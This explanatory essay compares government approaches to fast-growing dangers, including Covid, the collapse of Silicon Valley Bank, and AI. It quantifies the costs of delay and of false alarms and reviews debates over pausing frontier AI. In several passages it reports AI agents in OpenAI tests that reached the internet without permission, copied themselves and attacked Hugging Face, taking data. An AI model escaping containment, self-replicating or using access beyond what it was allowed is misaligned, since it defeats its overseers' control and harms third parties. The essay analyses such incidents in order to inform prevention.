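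| Covid-19 in Britain | About ten weeks | Doubling every few days | No | Doctors and laboratories, first in China | Preparedness, then reaction |
| Covid-19 in South Korea | About seven weeks before the first large cluster | Similar at first | No | The same, plus its own test sites | None badly in early 2020 |
| Swine flu, 1976 | About eight months before the next winter | None outside one army camp | Not for people whom the vaccine harmed | State and federal laboratories | Reaction, which had no agreed trigger |
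| Attack on Hugging Face | More than six weeks | Hours, once the agents were inside | Not for copied data | OpenAI and Hugging Face, half each | Prevention and monitoring |
| Silicon Valley Bank | About five years | Hours, once the run began | Mostly, at a high price | The bank and its examiners | Prevention |
| Job losses from AI | Unclear, probably years | Slow so far | Partly | Employers and payroll firms | Too early to say |

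A lack of warning was rarely the main problem. In Britain, at OpenAI and at the bank, somebody noticed the danger weeks or years before the worst of the harm, but the people who could have stopped it did not act in time. However, these are well-known failures, and few people write reports about warnings that were dealt with promptly, so the cases probably make officials look worse at handling warnings than they usually are.

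### The cost of delay

Suppose an outbreak has infected 100 people and the number doubles every three days. It reaches 200 after three days, 400 after six and about 500 after seven. If officials have a measure that stops the growth completely, using it a week late results in about five times as many infections as using it immediately. In general, if harm doubles every *T* days, a delay of *D* days multiplies it by 2^(*D*/*T*), which in this case is 2^(7/3), or about 5.

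| Doubling time | One day late | One week late | Two weeks late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1.3 times the harm | 5 times | 25 times |
| 7 days | 1.1 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 30 days | 1.02 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |

A small error in estimating the doubling time can greatly change the expected harm from delay. An official who believes it is five days when it is three will expect a week's delay to multiply the harm by 2.6 instead of 5. AI agents could double in number within hours. OpenAI's responders took about five and a half hours to start shutting down the tests on 19 July 2026. If the agents had been copying themselves and doubling every hour, there would have been about 45 times as many by then.

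Modellers estimated that England's one-week delay in locking down in 2020 led to about 23,000 more deaths by 1 July. That is roughly half of the nearly 50,000 Covid-19 deaths England had by then, so the delay seems to have doubled the toll. With a three-day doubling time, the formula would give a fivefold increase. Voluntary caution before the lockdown probably explains part of the difference.

The formula does not apply to harm that grows steadily. If 10,000 people a month lose their jobs, a three-month delay leaves 30,000 without help and a six-month delay leaves 60,000. It also doesn't apply when the harm is over quickly. Once an agent has copied a private file, another day makes little difference to that file, though it may give the agent time to use a stolen password elsewhere. In an epidemic, the formula eventually stops applying because the disease runs out of people to infect. In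 1976 swine flu was not spreading, so waiting would have done no damage and would have spared the people whom the vaccine harmed.

Delay can also be worse than the formula predicts, because the formula holds only if the measure still works when officials use it. For example, a government that could have acted alone on Monday by shutting down one data centre may need help from ten other countries by Thursday.

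### The cost of false alarms

A government that reacted to every rumour would avoid delay but waste a great deal of money. Suppose evacuating a town costs £1 million and would avert a loss of £20 million if a flood came. Evacuation is worthwhile on average if the probability of a flood is above 5 per cent, because 5 per cent of £20 million is £1 million. In general, if acting costs *C* and would avert a loss *L*, the threshold probability is *C*/*L*.

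A council that follows this rule perfectly may still order most of its evacuations for floods that never come. If it gets 100 warnings that each carry a 5 per cent chance of a flood, it spends £100 million on evacuations and avoids £100 million in losses from five floods. It therefore breaks even with 19 false alarms for every real flood, so a single false alarm is weak evidence of a bad decision.

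The rule also helps explain why experts who agree on the downsides of acting and of waiting can disagree about what to do. Most of the American government's advisers in 1976 put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent. With a threshold of 5 per cent, some should have favoured acting and others opposed it. Measures with smaller downsides have lower thresholds, so stockpiling the swine flu vaccine made sense at a lower probability than injecting it. Pausing OpenAI's tests on 27 June would have delayed research by a few days. If a break-in was 100 times as harmful as that delay, a 1 per cent chance of one was enough to justify pausing.

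#### Losses that last

A permanent loss lowers the threshold. If the flood costs the town £20 million once, the threshold is 5 per cent. If it also drives away the main employer and costs £20 million a year for ten years, the loss is £200 million and the threshold falls to 0.5 per cent. An irreversible action, such as giving an injection, raises the threshold.

The loss from human extinction is so large that almost any probability of it would justify almost any expense. The rule is not much use in such cases, since anyone can propose a disaster and attach a tiny probability to it. Officials then need some minimum standard of evidence before they multiply the probability by the loss.

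#### Waiting for better information

The simple rule assumes that officials must decide now. If they can wait, they may learn whether the danger is real, but the harm grows in the meantime. In this invented example, acting still costs the council £1 million. If the danger is real, acting today still averts £20 million of harm, reducing the total from £22 million to £2 million. In a week, the council will know for certain whether the danger is real.

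Suppose the harm doubles every three days and *p* is the probability that the danger is real. Acting today has an expected cost of £1 million plus *p* × £2 million. If the council waits, it loses nothing if the danger is false, but if the danger is real it pays £1 million to act and suffers about £10 million of harm. The expected cost of waiting is therefore about *p* × £11 million, so acting today costs less on average when *p* is above about 1/9, or 11 per cent.

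| Doubling time | Harm if the danger is real and the council waits a week | Act today if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | £22 million, the maximum | 5 per cent |
| 3 days | £10 million | 11 per cent |
| 30 days | £2.4 million | 74 per cent |

The council should usually wait for the facts if growth is slow. When growth is very fast, the facts arrive too late to be useful, so the threshold is the same as if the council had to decide today. Real officials are seldom certain after a week, so waiting is less attractive than the table suggests.

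#### Repeated alarms and lost trust

False alarms can make later warnings less effective. If only half the residents leave after several false alarms, an evacuation averts £10 million in losses instead of £20 million. It still costs nearly as much, because the council has to open the shelters and pay the crews, so the threshold for ordering one roughly doubles to 10 per cent.

Officials can include the damage a false alarm does to public trust, *F*, by raising the threshold to (*C* + *F*)/(*L* + *F*). If *F* is £1 million, that is 2/21, or 9.5 per cent. But people also lose trust in a government that fails to warn them. If a missed flood also does £20 million of damage to trust, the threshold falls to 2/41, or just under 5 per cent. An official who counts only the trust lost through a false alarm will therefore wait too long. That loss may also be smaller than officials fear, since Neustadt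 and Fineberg thought the swine flu programme had little net effect on the public.

### Silicon Valley Bank: a trigger that came too late

A trigger helps only if it measures something that changes early enough. Since the early 1990s, American bank regulators have had a legal trigger based on a bank's capital, which is roughly what would be left if the bank sold everything it owned and paid everyone it owed. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, explains that regulators sort banks into five categories by capital. As a bank falls through the lower categories, regulators have to take increasingly severe action, which can include making it dismiss directors. If its capital becomes critically low, they can close it.

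Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets almost tripled between 2019 and 2021, while the median growth at 19 similar banks was 33 per cent. Much of its money came from customers with more than $250,000 in their accounts, the federal insurance limit, so they had reason to withdraw it at the first sign of trouble. The bank put much of this money into long-term securities, which fell in value when interest rates rose in 2022. Accounting rules let it leave most of those losses out of its official capital until it sold the securities. As a result, GAO found, the bank's capital measures were still strong in 2022.

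Examiners from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had seen other signs. At the end of 2019 the bank had 17 unresolved problems on their list, three of them involving risk management or the bank's ability to pay out cash. Officials later said the bank had three times as many problems as the average bank in its group. The examiners were supposed to consider the number of open problems, but their procedures didn't define how many were too many. They started an enforcement action in the summer of 2022 and had not finished it by March 2023.

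On 9 March depositors tried to withdraw more than $42 billion, nearly a quarter of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits at the end of 2022. Claims Journal's *Many to Blame for Silicon Valley Bank Failure, Fed Official Tells Congress* (2023) reports that Michael Barr, then head of supervision at the Federal Reserve, told Congress he had never seen a run of that scale and speed. CBS News' *Federal Reserve report blames Silicon Valley Bank execs — and itself* notes that runs in 2008 took days, but that social media helped this one happen in hours. California closed the bank the next day.

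Officials were able to react over a weekend because existing laws let them make exceptions in an emergency. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2023) recounts that on Sunday 12 March, as New York closed a second bank, Signature, the treasury secretary allowed the federal insurer to guarantee every deposit at both banks, however large. The Federal Reserve also created a programme to lend to other banks, and had lent about $74 billion through it by 19 April. Officials believed that more runs would follow without the guarantee, a judgement that GAO did not assess. The insurer first estimated that Silicon Valley Bank's failure would cost it $20 billion. The Federal Reserve's inspector general, quoted by beSpacific, later put the cost at $16.1 billion.

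The auditors had recommended considering triggers other than capital in 2011, 12 years before the run. Congress had also told the Federal Reserve to write rules for intervening early at large banks, but the Fed never finalized the rules it proposed in 2012. Fed officials argue that fixed criteria would limit examiners' discretion when a bank has unusual problems. They have a point, because a trigger based on fast growth would also flag healthy banks, and earlier triggers generally produce more false alarms.

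One compromise is to require officials to act or explain in writing why they did not. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted a version of this rule in August 2023 for serious problems that a bank has repeated or failed to correct. The Federal Reserve agreed to write clearer criteria of its own, but GAO later reported that it had not yet done so.

The same compromise would suit AI developers. California's reporting law depends largely on deaths, injuries and billion-dollar losses. Like a bank's capital, these are late signs of a problem. A rule could instead require staff to stop a test, or justify continuing it, whenever agents reached the internet without permission. Such a rule would have applied to OpenAI in May 2026.

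### What voters reward

Politicians may neglect prevention because it wins them few votes. To test this, Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, matched federal disaster spending with votes in more than 3,000 American counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They asked whether the president's party did better in a county when the county had received more money in the previous three years. Their method controls for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

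When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, or one extra vote for about every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, which in this study includes prevention such as flood control, had no detectable effect on the vote, whatever its size and even when a project was finished within one presidential term. Relief won votes only when individuals received the money directly, as when a farmer was paid for a lost crop, and not when it was spent on work such as clearing a town's debris.

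Federal spending matched these incentives. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1. That does not prove voters caused the imbalance. Healy and Malhotra interviewed officials who also blamed public criticism after disasters, which had focused on failures to help victims.

Newer studies of elections mostly agree. Morvan and Paty's *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (2023) studied French mayors who sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. Prevention plans protected their towns' budgets when disasters struck, but voters did not reward the mayors for them. *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action*, on The Journal of Politics blog, found that incumbents who promised money for rebuilding gained support after the German floods of 2021. In California, officials temporarily stopped insurers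 from dropping homeowners in areas at risk of wildfire. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* found no overall gain for incumbents from this, though they did slightly better where people had previously had little trouble with insurance.

The main disagreement comes from surveys. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) report that 69 per cent of 2,932 Americans surveyed in 2021 wanted the government to put spending on prevention first, while 20 per cent chose relief. A second survey in 2023 gave similar results. Respondents also rated imaginary governors seeking re-election. Raising spending on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as raising it on relief, even though respondents were told that either would mean higher taxes and cuts elsewhere.

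The people in these surveys were not a random sample, and it is easy to support prevention in a questionnaire. Gilens and colleagues therefore also looked at real votes. They found 11 referendums dealing only with disaster prevention or preparedness that state legislatures had put on general election ballots since 1990. Voters approved 82 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of such referendums on all subjects. This suggests that voters are willing to pay, although with only 11 cases, one more defeat would have cut the approval rate to 73 per cent.

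Both sets of findings make sense if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. People in the survey were told exactly what each governor had done, but in a real election, a family remembers the relief cheque and may never learn who paid for the flood wall. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) says officials should feel "emboldened" by the results, but this advice is untested. Researchers could test it by publicising prevention projects in some randomly chosen districts and comparing the next election there with the same election elsewhere.

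### What a dollar of prevention saves

Healy and Malhotra also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness reduced disaster damage by about $7 over the next four years and by about $15 in total. For the four-year figure, a 1 per cent increase in spending cost $6.7 million and reduced damage by 0.105 per cent of $47 billion, or $49.4 million, which is $7.40 per dollar spent. But the 0.105 has a large statistical error, so the plausible range is from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar.

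People now more often quote the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2020). It estimates that federal mitigation grants since 1995 cost $27 billion and will save $160 billion, or $6 per dollar spent, and that modern building codes save $11 per dollar. These figures are good evidence that many such projects are worthwhile, but they do not mean that a treasury will get its money back six times over. In the report's breakdown, the largest share of the savings from grants, 43 per cent, is the value of avoiding deaths, injuries and trauma. Avoided property damage comes to $58 billion, or about $2 per dollar spent. For grants against wind damage, it is only $3.5 billion on spending of $13.6 billion. Storm shelters can still be a good investment, because their purpose is to save lives.

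Average savings can also mislead a government deciding what to fund next. RAND explains that FEMA normally funds a project only if its expected benefits at least equal its costs, so the studies leave out many poor projects. If officials chose the best projects first, the next one will save less. Savings also vary by state. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Data Highlight State-by-State Benefits of Federal Natural Disaster Mitigation Grants* (2019) reports savings per dollar of $6.81 in Kansas but $3.26 in California, though it notes that some states had few projects in the sample.

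The estimates also depend heavily on how analysts value savings in the distant future. At the 7 per cent discount rate that the institute questions, $1 million saved in 30 years is worth about $131,000 today, compared with about $412,000 at 3 per cent. Most of the savings are forecasts, and GAO found that FEMA had assessed some effects of its projects but could do more to assess them.

The institute lists the value of warning systems among its open questions, so its ratios cannot show whether a dollar is better spent on flood walls or on forecasting. The ratios are even less useful for AI, because nobody has figures for AI agents comparable to what engineers know about how often hurricanes hit Florida and how roofs fail in them.

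### How the phases help and hinder each other

Each phase is more useful when the others work. California's emergency office can receive a report about a dangerous AI test but cannot stop the test. British ministers can seize property in an emergency, but that power would be useless against an AI agent if nobody could tell them which data centre it was in. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners had the information and the legal powers but no rule connecting the two.

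This matters for budgets. Suppose a government has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a dangerous AI agent, a 20 per cent chance of getting the warning to the right person in time and a 90 per cent chance of then stopping the agent. If these chances are independent, its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9, or about 16 per cent. Perfect detection would raise that only to 18 per cent. Increasing the chance of a timely warning to 50 per cent, perhaps with a staffed telephone line and a clear rule about when to call, would raise it to about 40 per cent.

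The phases can also interfere with each other. Generous relief makes prevention less urgent, as it did for American towns that expected the federal government to pay most of the costs after a flood. The bank rescue may have had a similar effect, since customers with very large accounts learned that the government might protect them anyway. By law, the insurer must recover the cost of covering those accounts through a special charge on banks, so careful banks help pay for careless ones. Letting the customers lose their money would have taught them to be more careful, but it might have started runs at other banks.

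Emergencies also draw staff away from preparation, as no-deal Brexit planning did in Britain. Governments can limit this by giving the preparation team its own budget and forbidding other departments to borrow its staff, though a minister in a crisis will be tempted to break that rule.

Punishment after an incident can weaken monitoring before the next one. The lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, may make developers less open. Aviation regulators in several countries therefore protect people who promptly report honest mistakes, while still punishing recklessness and concealment. An AI regulator could do the same for reports of near misses, and so learn about weak controls before anyone outside the developer is hurt.

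## Which phase should come first

Governments have limited money and limited time to pass laws, so they can't put every phase first. In 2026, people who agreed that AI could do great damage still disagreed about where to start. Some wanted to slow its development. Others wanted to make society more resilient to shocks, agree in advance on what would trigger action, or prepare treaties for use after a disaster. Hardly any would abandon the other phases, so they mostly disagree about what to do next.

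### Prevention first

The case for prevention is that some losses are permanent and some dangers grow too fast for anyone to react. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, an AI company, so he is asking for limits on his own industry.

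In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) are that AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer and that a group of agents attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or attack computers, so researchers could have learned little from studying them. Today's models can do both, and he believes another year or two of research on them would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

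On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with five parts:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers examine each model, and the government can block its training, internal use or release.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.
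- A much more capable new model waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before it helps to build later ones.
- The law moderates how fast the whole industry advances.

Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, because he thinks authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first. He says he wants a law instead of promises because "the defection of one company" could endanger the public (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

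AI company employees had asked for something more modest in July. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, in case the world needs them. It had 1,171 signatories that month and 1,386 by mid-September. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, commented that the idea works only if countries do it together, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". The letter is a call for preparedness, since nobody can order a slowdown in an emergency without a way to check who is complying.

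The proposed waiting period would delay research by much less than a year, because researchers would keep using the old model during the wait. Suppose the old model lets them work three times as fast as they could without AI, and the new one four times as fast. In a 60-day wait they do 180 days' worth of work instead of 240, and the new model then lets them make up the missing 60 in 15 days. If the new model makes them 12 times as fast, the wait sets them back 45 days.

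These delays add up over several AI models. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay ASI (artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people) by 37 days. They used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group.

The AI Futures Project's own estimates are similar. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) expects a 60-to-90-day wait to delay AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible, then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead. Nobody can check these forecasts against a past case, but a 60-day wait seems unlikely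 to produce the year or two that Amodei wants.

Critics also question who benefits. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry's biggest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that large developers can absorb the fixed costs, while businesses with small custom models can't. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already objected in September to letting the industry regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

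Lawmakers can address Sacks's point by applying the rules only to the largest developers, as New York does. VandeHei and Allen mention a weaker reply, that small models are dangerous too, but that would be a reason to impose the costs on small firms as well.

Karpf's objection is harder to dismiss, because a speed limit tends to preserve the existing ranking. In Amodei's defence, he would let the government block Anthropic's models along with everyone else's. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted only to keep out competitors would have little reason to ask for either. Even so, officials would depend on the leading companies' expertise to write the detailed rules, which would give those companies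 many chances to shape them.

### Resilience first

In his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known case against putting prevention first. He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with dangers once they appear and learn from them. He argued that a society that relies on anticipation spends heavily on harms that never come and has less left for the ones nobody foresaw, while wealth, knowledge and spare capacity are useful whatever happens.

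Prevention can also cause deaths that nobody counts. Suppose a regulator spends two extra years checking a drug that would save 1,000 people a year. If the drug turns out to be safe, 2,000 people have died because of the delay, but no family knows that its relative was one of them. Restricting AI can do similar hidden harm. The researchers who found the PHP flaws used AI models, and a rule that limited how well models can hack would also have made them less useful to defenders.

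Wildavsky accepted prevention for dangers that people understand well and can predict. The year 2000 computer bug was such a danger. Wildavsky died in 1993, before anyone had to apply his argument to modern AI.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, whose effects took decades because people and organisations change slowly. They recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They argue that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal. For example, restricting powerful models to a few companies would leave everyone dependent on those companies' security.

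They prefer defences close to the harm. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, but a mail filter can check the sender and count how many other people got the same message.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since developed their position. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stressed that normal does not mean mundane or predictable. In November 2026 they founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI "transformative" but expect the pace of human and organisational change to hold back its effects. They also describe resilience as the most neglected defence. Narayanan had said of preparations for catastrophic risks, in undated slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, that "we have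 work to do but we're on track". That is hard to reconcile with the neglect of resilience, which is the main defence.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a practical way to find such defences. The method is to take as given what AI can do and who has it, then look for ways to reduce the harm. In one example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff and steal sensitive information.

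| Step | What happens | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | The criminal looks for people to target | Make staff names and contact details harder to find |
| Defend | Staff receive the emails | Train them, flag suspicious messages and require a second person's approval for access |
| Remedy | The criminal has stolen files to sell | Have false documents among the real ones, so that buyers can't trust them |

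Controls on developers get weaker as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. A government that wanted to control everyone who could build a given model would eventually have to watch individual citizens. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want adaptation to complement controls on developers, but do not claim it can replace them.

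Some critics accept the economics of the normal-technology view but not its conclusion about risk. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes that gradual effects make AI a normal technology, but allows that some of the policy advice may be right for other reasons. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from May 2026, replies to a critic who agrees that AI has so far affected the economy like any other technology. That critic still wants the government to restrict what companies can release, because AI could quickly become dangerous in many new areas. The paper argues that society can become more resilient without such powers, though governments have been reluctant to pay for it.

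The attack on Hugging Face supports the critics on speed, because the agents needed only one test and a route to the internet, so slow adoption did not delay it. But it also supports the case for resilience, since Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the intrusion and limited the damage. A more serious objection is that a society can learn from its mistakes, as a town does when it raises its wall after a flood, only if it survives them. Nobody could learn from human extinction, and improving hospitals after a pandemic would do little to make up for the deaths of a large share of the population.

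### Thresholds first

If-then commitments are meant to work without a forecast. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, explained them in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They require an AI developer to have particular protections in place if its model gains a particular dangerous ability. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer would have to make sure customers couldn't get that help and thieves couldn't steal the model. Otherwise it would have to hold the model back.

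Someone who thinks this will happen next year and someone who thinks it never will can both sign a commitment that applies only if it happens, because the sceptic expects never to have to act on it. The developer doesn't have to know when it will happen, but has to test often enough to notice when it does.

Frontier safety policies are collections of these commitments, and governments have begun to build on them. The EU's Code of Practice asks companies to define at least one level of danger beyond what their current models can do and to estimate when they might pass it. California makes large developers follow the policies they publish. A Chinese framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI uses "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, according to Zhang and colleagues. On the day Amodei published his five principles, OpenAI's leaders proposed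 shared limits, and each developer would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next limit.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that AI developers set different thresholds and that nobody can reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. Disputes about thresholds have blocked action in climate negotiations and could do the same for AI. The researchers also warn that commercial pressure tends to override voluntary restraint.

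Anthropic's record shows how these policies can work and how they can weaken. In September 2023 the company promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its protections. The policy worked as intended in May 2025. After inconclusive tests, the company could not rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, would help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, so it put stricter protections on the model.

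In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it publishes regular risk reports. It explained that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could achieve some of the strongest protections alone. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would determine how fast the technology advanced.

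Chris Painter of the nonprofit evaluator METR told *Time* that the change was evidence that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI's abilities. He also worried that without clear thresholds, danger could build gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

Anthropic's reasons are plausible, but a company could use them to justify dropping almost any burdensome promise its rivals had not made. Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has allowed it to loosen its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If several developers have such clauses, the first to skimp on safeguards gives the others a reason to do the same.

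Supporters of thresholds reply that the law should set them. California's law does this only in part, because a developer can change its policy as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can therefore punish a company more easily for breaking its policy than for weakening it. In November Anthropic delayed training its next model until January, and Amodei said no incident had prompted this. This shows that a company may still slow down voluntarily, but no outsider could have required the delay.

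### Crisis readiness first

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that governments will agree on much in time. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, they argue that the United States has no incentive to limit its AI industry through a treaty, that China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models' weights, and that other countries mostly want access to the technology. Governments also lack money and staff. Britain launched its AI institute with £100 million over two years, which they say is less than major developers spend in a week.

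A disaster could break this deadlock by making inaction unacceptable. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that the opportunity would be brief, because public attention moves on and companies go back to defending their interests. They want governments to prepare beforehand, with draft treaties that include agreed red lines, ways to shut models down, contacts between rival countries, and AI institutes with a formal role in a crisis. They selected three past crises to show how much preparation matters.

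| Crisis | Style of response | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Governments intervened directly | The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators, and the Basel III rules for banks |
| WannaCry, a 2017 attack that locked computers around the world | Experts and agencies worked through existing networks | Stronger national cyber authorities and clearer norms for how states should behave online |
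| Covid-19 | Governments improvised | A disjointed global response, which the paper treats as a cautionary tale |

Five months after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It helped that an international nuclear agency already existed and could host the talks. Chernobyl supports the claim that crises produce better rules when institutions are already in place, but it is one of three selected cases, which can't show how often that happens.

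Crises can also produce bad rules. In September 2008 the US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy troubled assets from banks. The Treasury's three-page draft law would have prevented any court from reviewing the secretary's decisions. Congress added oversight and passed a much longer version two weeks later, but had to write it while markets were falling.

Wilkinson and colleagues accept that crises have not reliably produced good governance, and argue that this is a reason to prepare. Officials who already have a tested draft are less likely to write a terrible one in a hurry. But the draft may fit the wrong crisis, as Britain's influenza strategy did, so it should consist of parts that governments can use separately.

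Their plan also depends on a disaster big enough to change politics but small enough to recover from, which nobody can arrange. The attack on Hugging Face was a mild test of how much governments will do after a warning. VandeHei and Allen noted on 2 December that no new laws had passed 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay. Yet the White House had already taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so governments can make some progress without a catastrophe.

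### Emergency powers and surveillance

A government with the power to stop a dangerous AI system could also abuse that power. An official who can order a data centre to cut off a customer could use the order against an opposition newspaper. Inspectors inside an AI company might read users' private conversations, and a minister who can block a model could favour developers who support the government.

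Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The National Security Agency later used one section of the act to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, and the public learned the details only in 2013, from a leak. An official oversight board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

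Emergency powers can also last far longer than the emergency. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025 because successive presidents had renewed it.

AI companies also complain about unpredictable use of government power. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were calling his ad hoc crackdown on AI worse than anything President Biden had proposed.

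Several safeguards would reduce these risks. Amodei wants any officials with the power to block models to follow a defined administrative process, so that they can't make arbitrary or secret decisions. Wilkinson and colleagues want emergency powers to have agreed triggers and democratic accountability. Governments could also let inspectors see test records and security logs but require a court order to read customers' conversations.

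Expiry dates on emergency powers help only if renewal is difficult. In 2004 the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed that a simple majority of the legislature could approve the first few months, but that each later extension should require more votes, rising from 60 to 70 and then 80 per cent. In a chamber of 100, 21 members could eventually end the emergency. That would protect strongly against abuse, but it could also end powers that the country still needed.

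Lifland expects disputes over blocking AI models no matter what procedure is used, because the science of assessing AI risk is too weak to settle them. He still prefers that the government have the power to block them, since the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own products. Defences such as mail filters and spare hospital capacity don't require that power, which is one of the best arguments for resilience.

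### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to different assumptions about four factual questions.

| View | Warning time | Predictability | Reversibility | Trust in the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention first | Too short to rely on reaction | Good enough to justify slowing down | Some losses are permanent | Officials can limit companies fairly |
| Resilience first | Usually long, because adoption is slow | Poor for specific dangers | Society can recover from most losses | Low for drastic powers |
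| Thresholds first | Long enough to act after a test result | The kind of danger is clear, but the date is not | Protections can arrive before the loss | Somebody can enforce the promises |
| Crisis readiness first | Too short for treaty talks | Some crisis is likely, in an unknown form | The first disaster is survivable | Governments will cooperate after a shock |

How much warning a government gets depends partly on who is monitoring the technology. With inspectors inside OpenAI, the government could have had the same weeks of warning as the company, which would have made thresholds and reaction more useful. But if AI begins to improve itself much faster, even inspectors may have little time between a worrying test result and a dangerous model.

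People can also predict a general danger but miss the specific form it takes. RAND's researchers warned about loss of control a year before the attack, but probably nobody foresaw that agents would turn a software service into a message board. Governments can therefore plan for the general danger, but should expect to be wrong about how it arrives. Researchers could use a record of near misses to see how wrong such predictions are, by comparing what developers had predicted with what happened.

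Some harms are much easier to reverse than others, so a government could sensibly put different phases first for different dangers. Someone who loses a job to AI can receive money and find other work, so early mistakes in policy on job losses are tolerable. The case for putting prevention first is much stronger for a released virus or for model weights that thousands of people have downloaded, because nobody can recall them.

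Trust in the state is the hardest of the four to settle with evidence, because it depends on future governments as well as the present one. Two people could agree that an AI model is dangerous and still disagree about whether a minister should be able to switch it off. They might narrow their disagreement by looking at how officials have used similar powers, how often courts overruled them and whether the powers ended on time.
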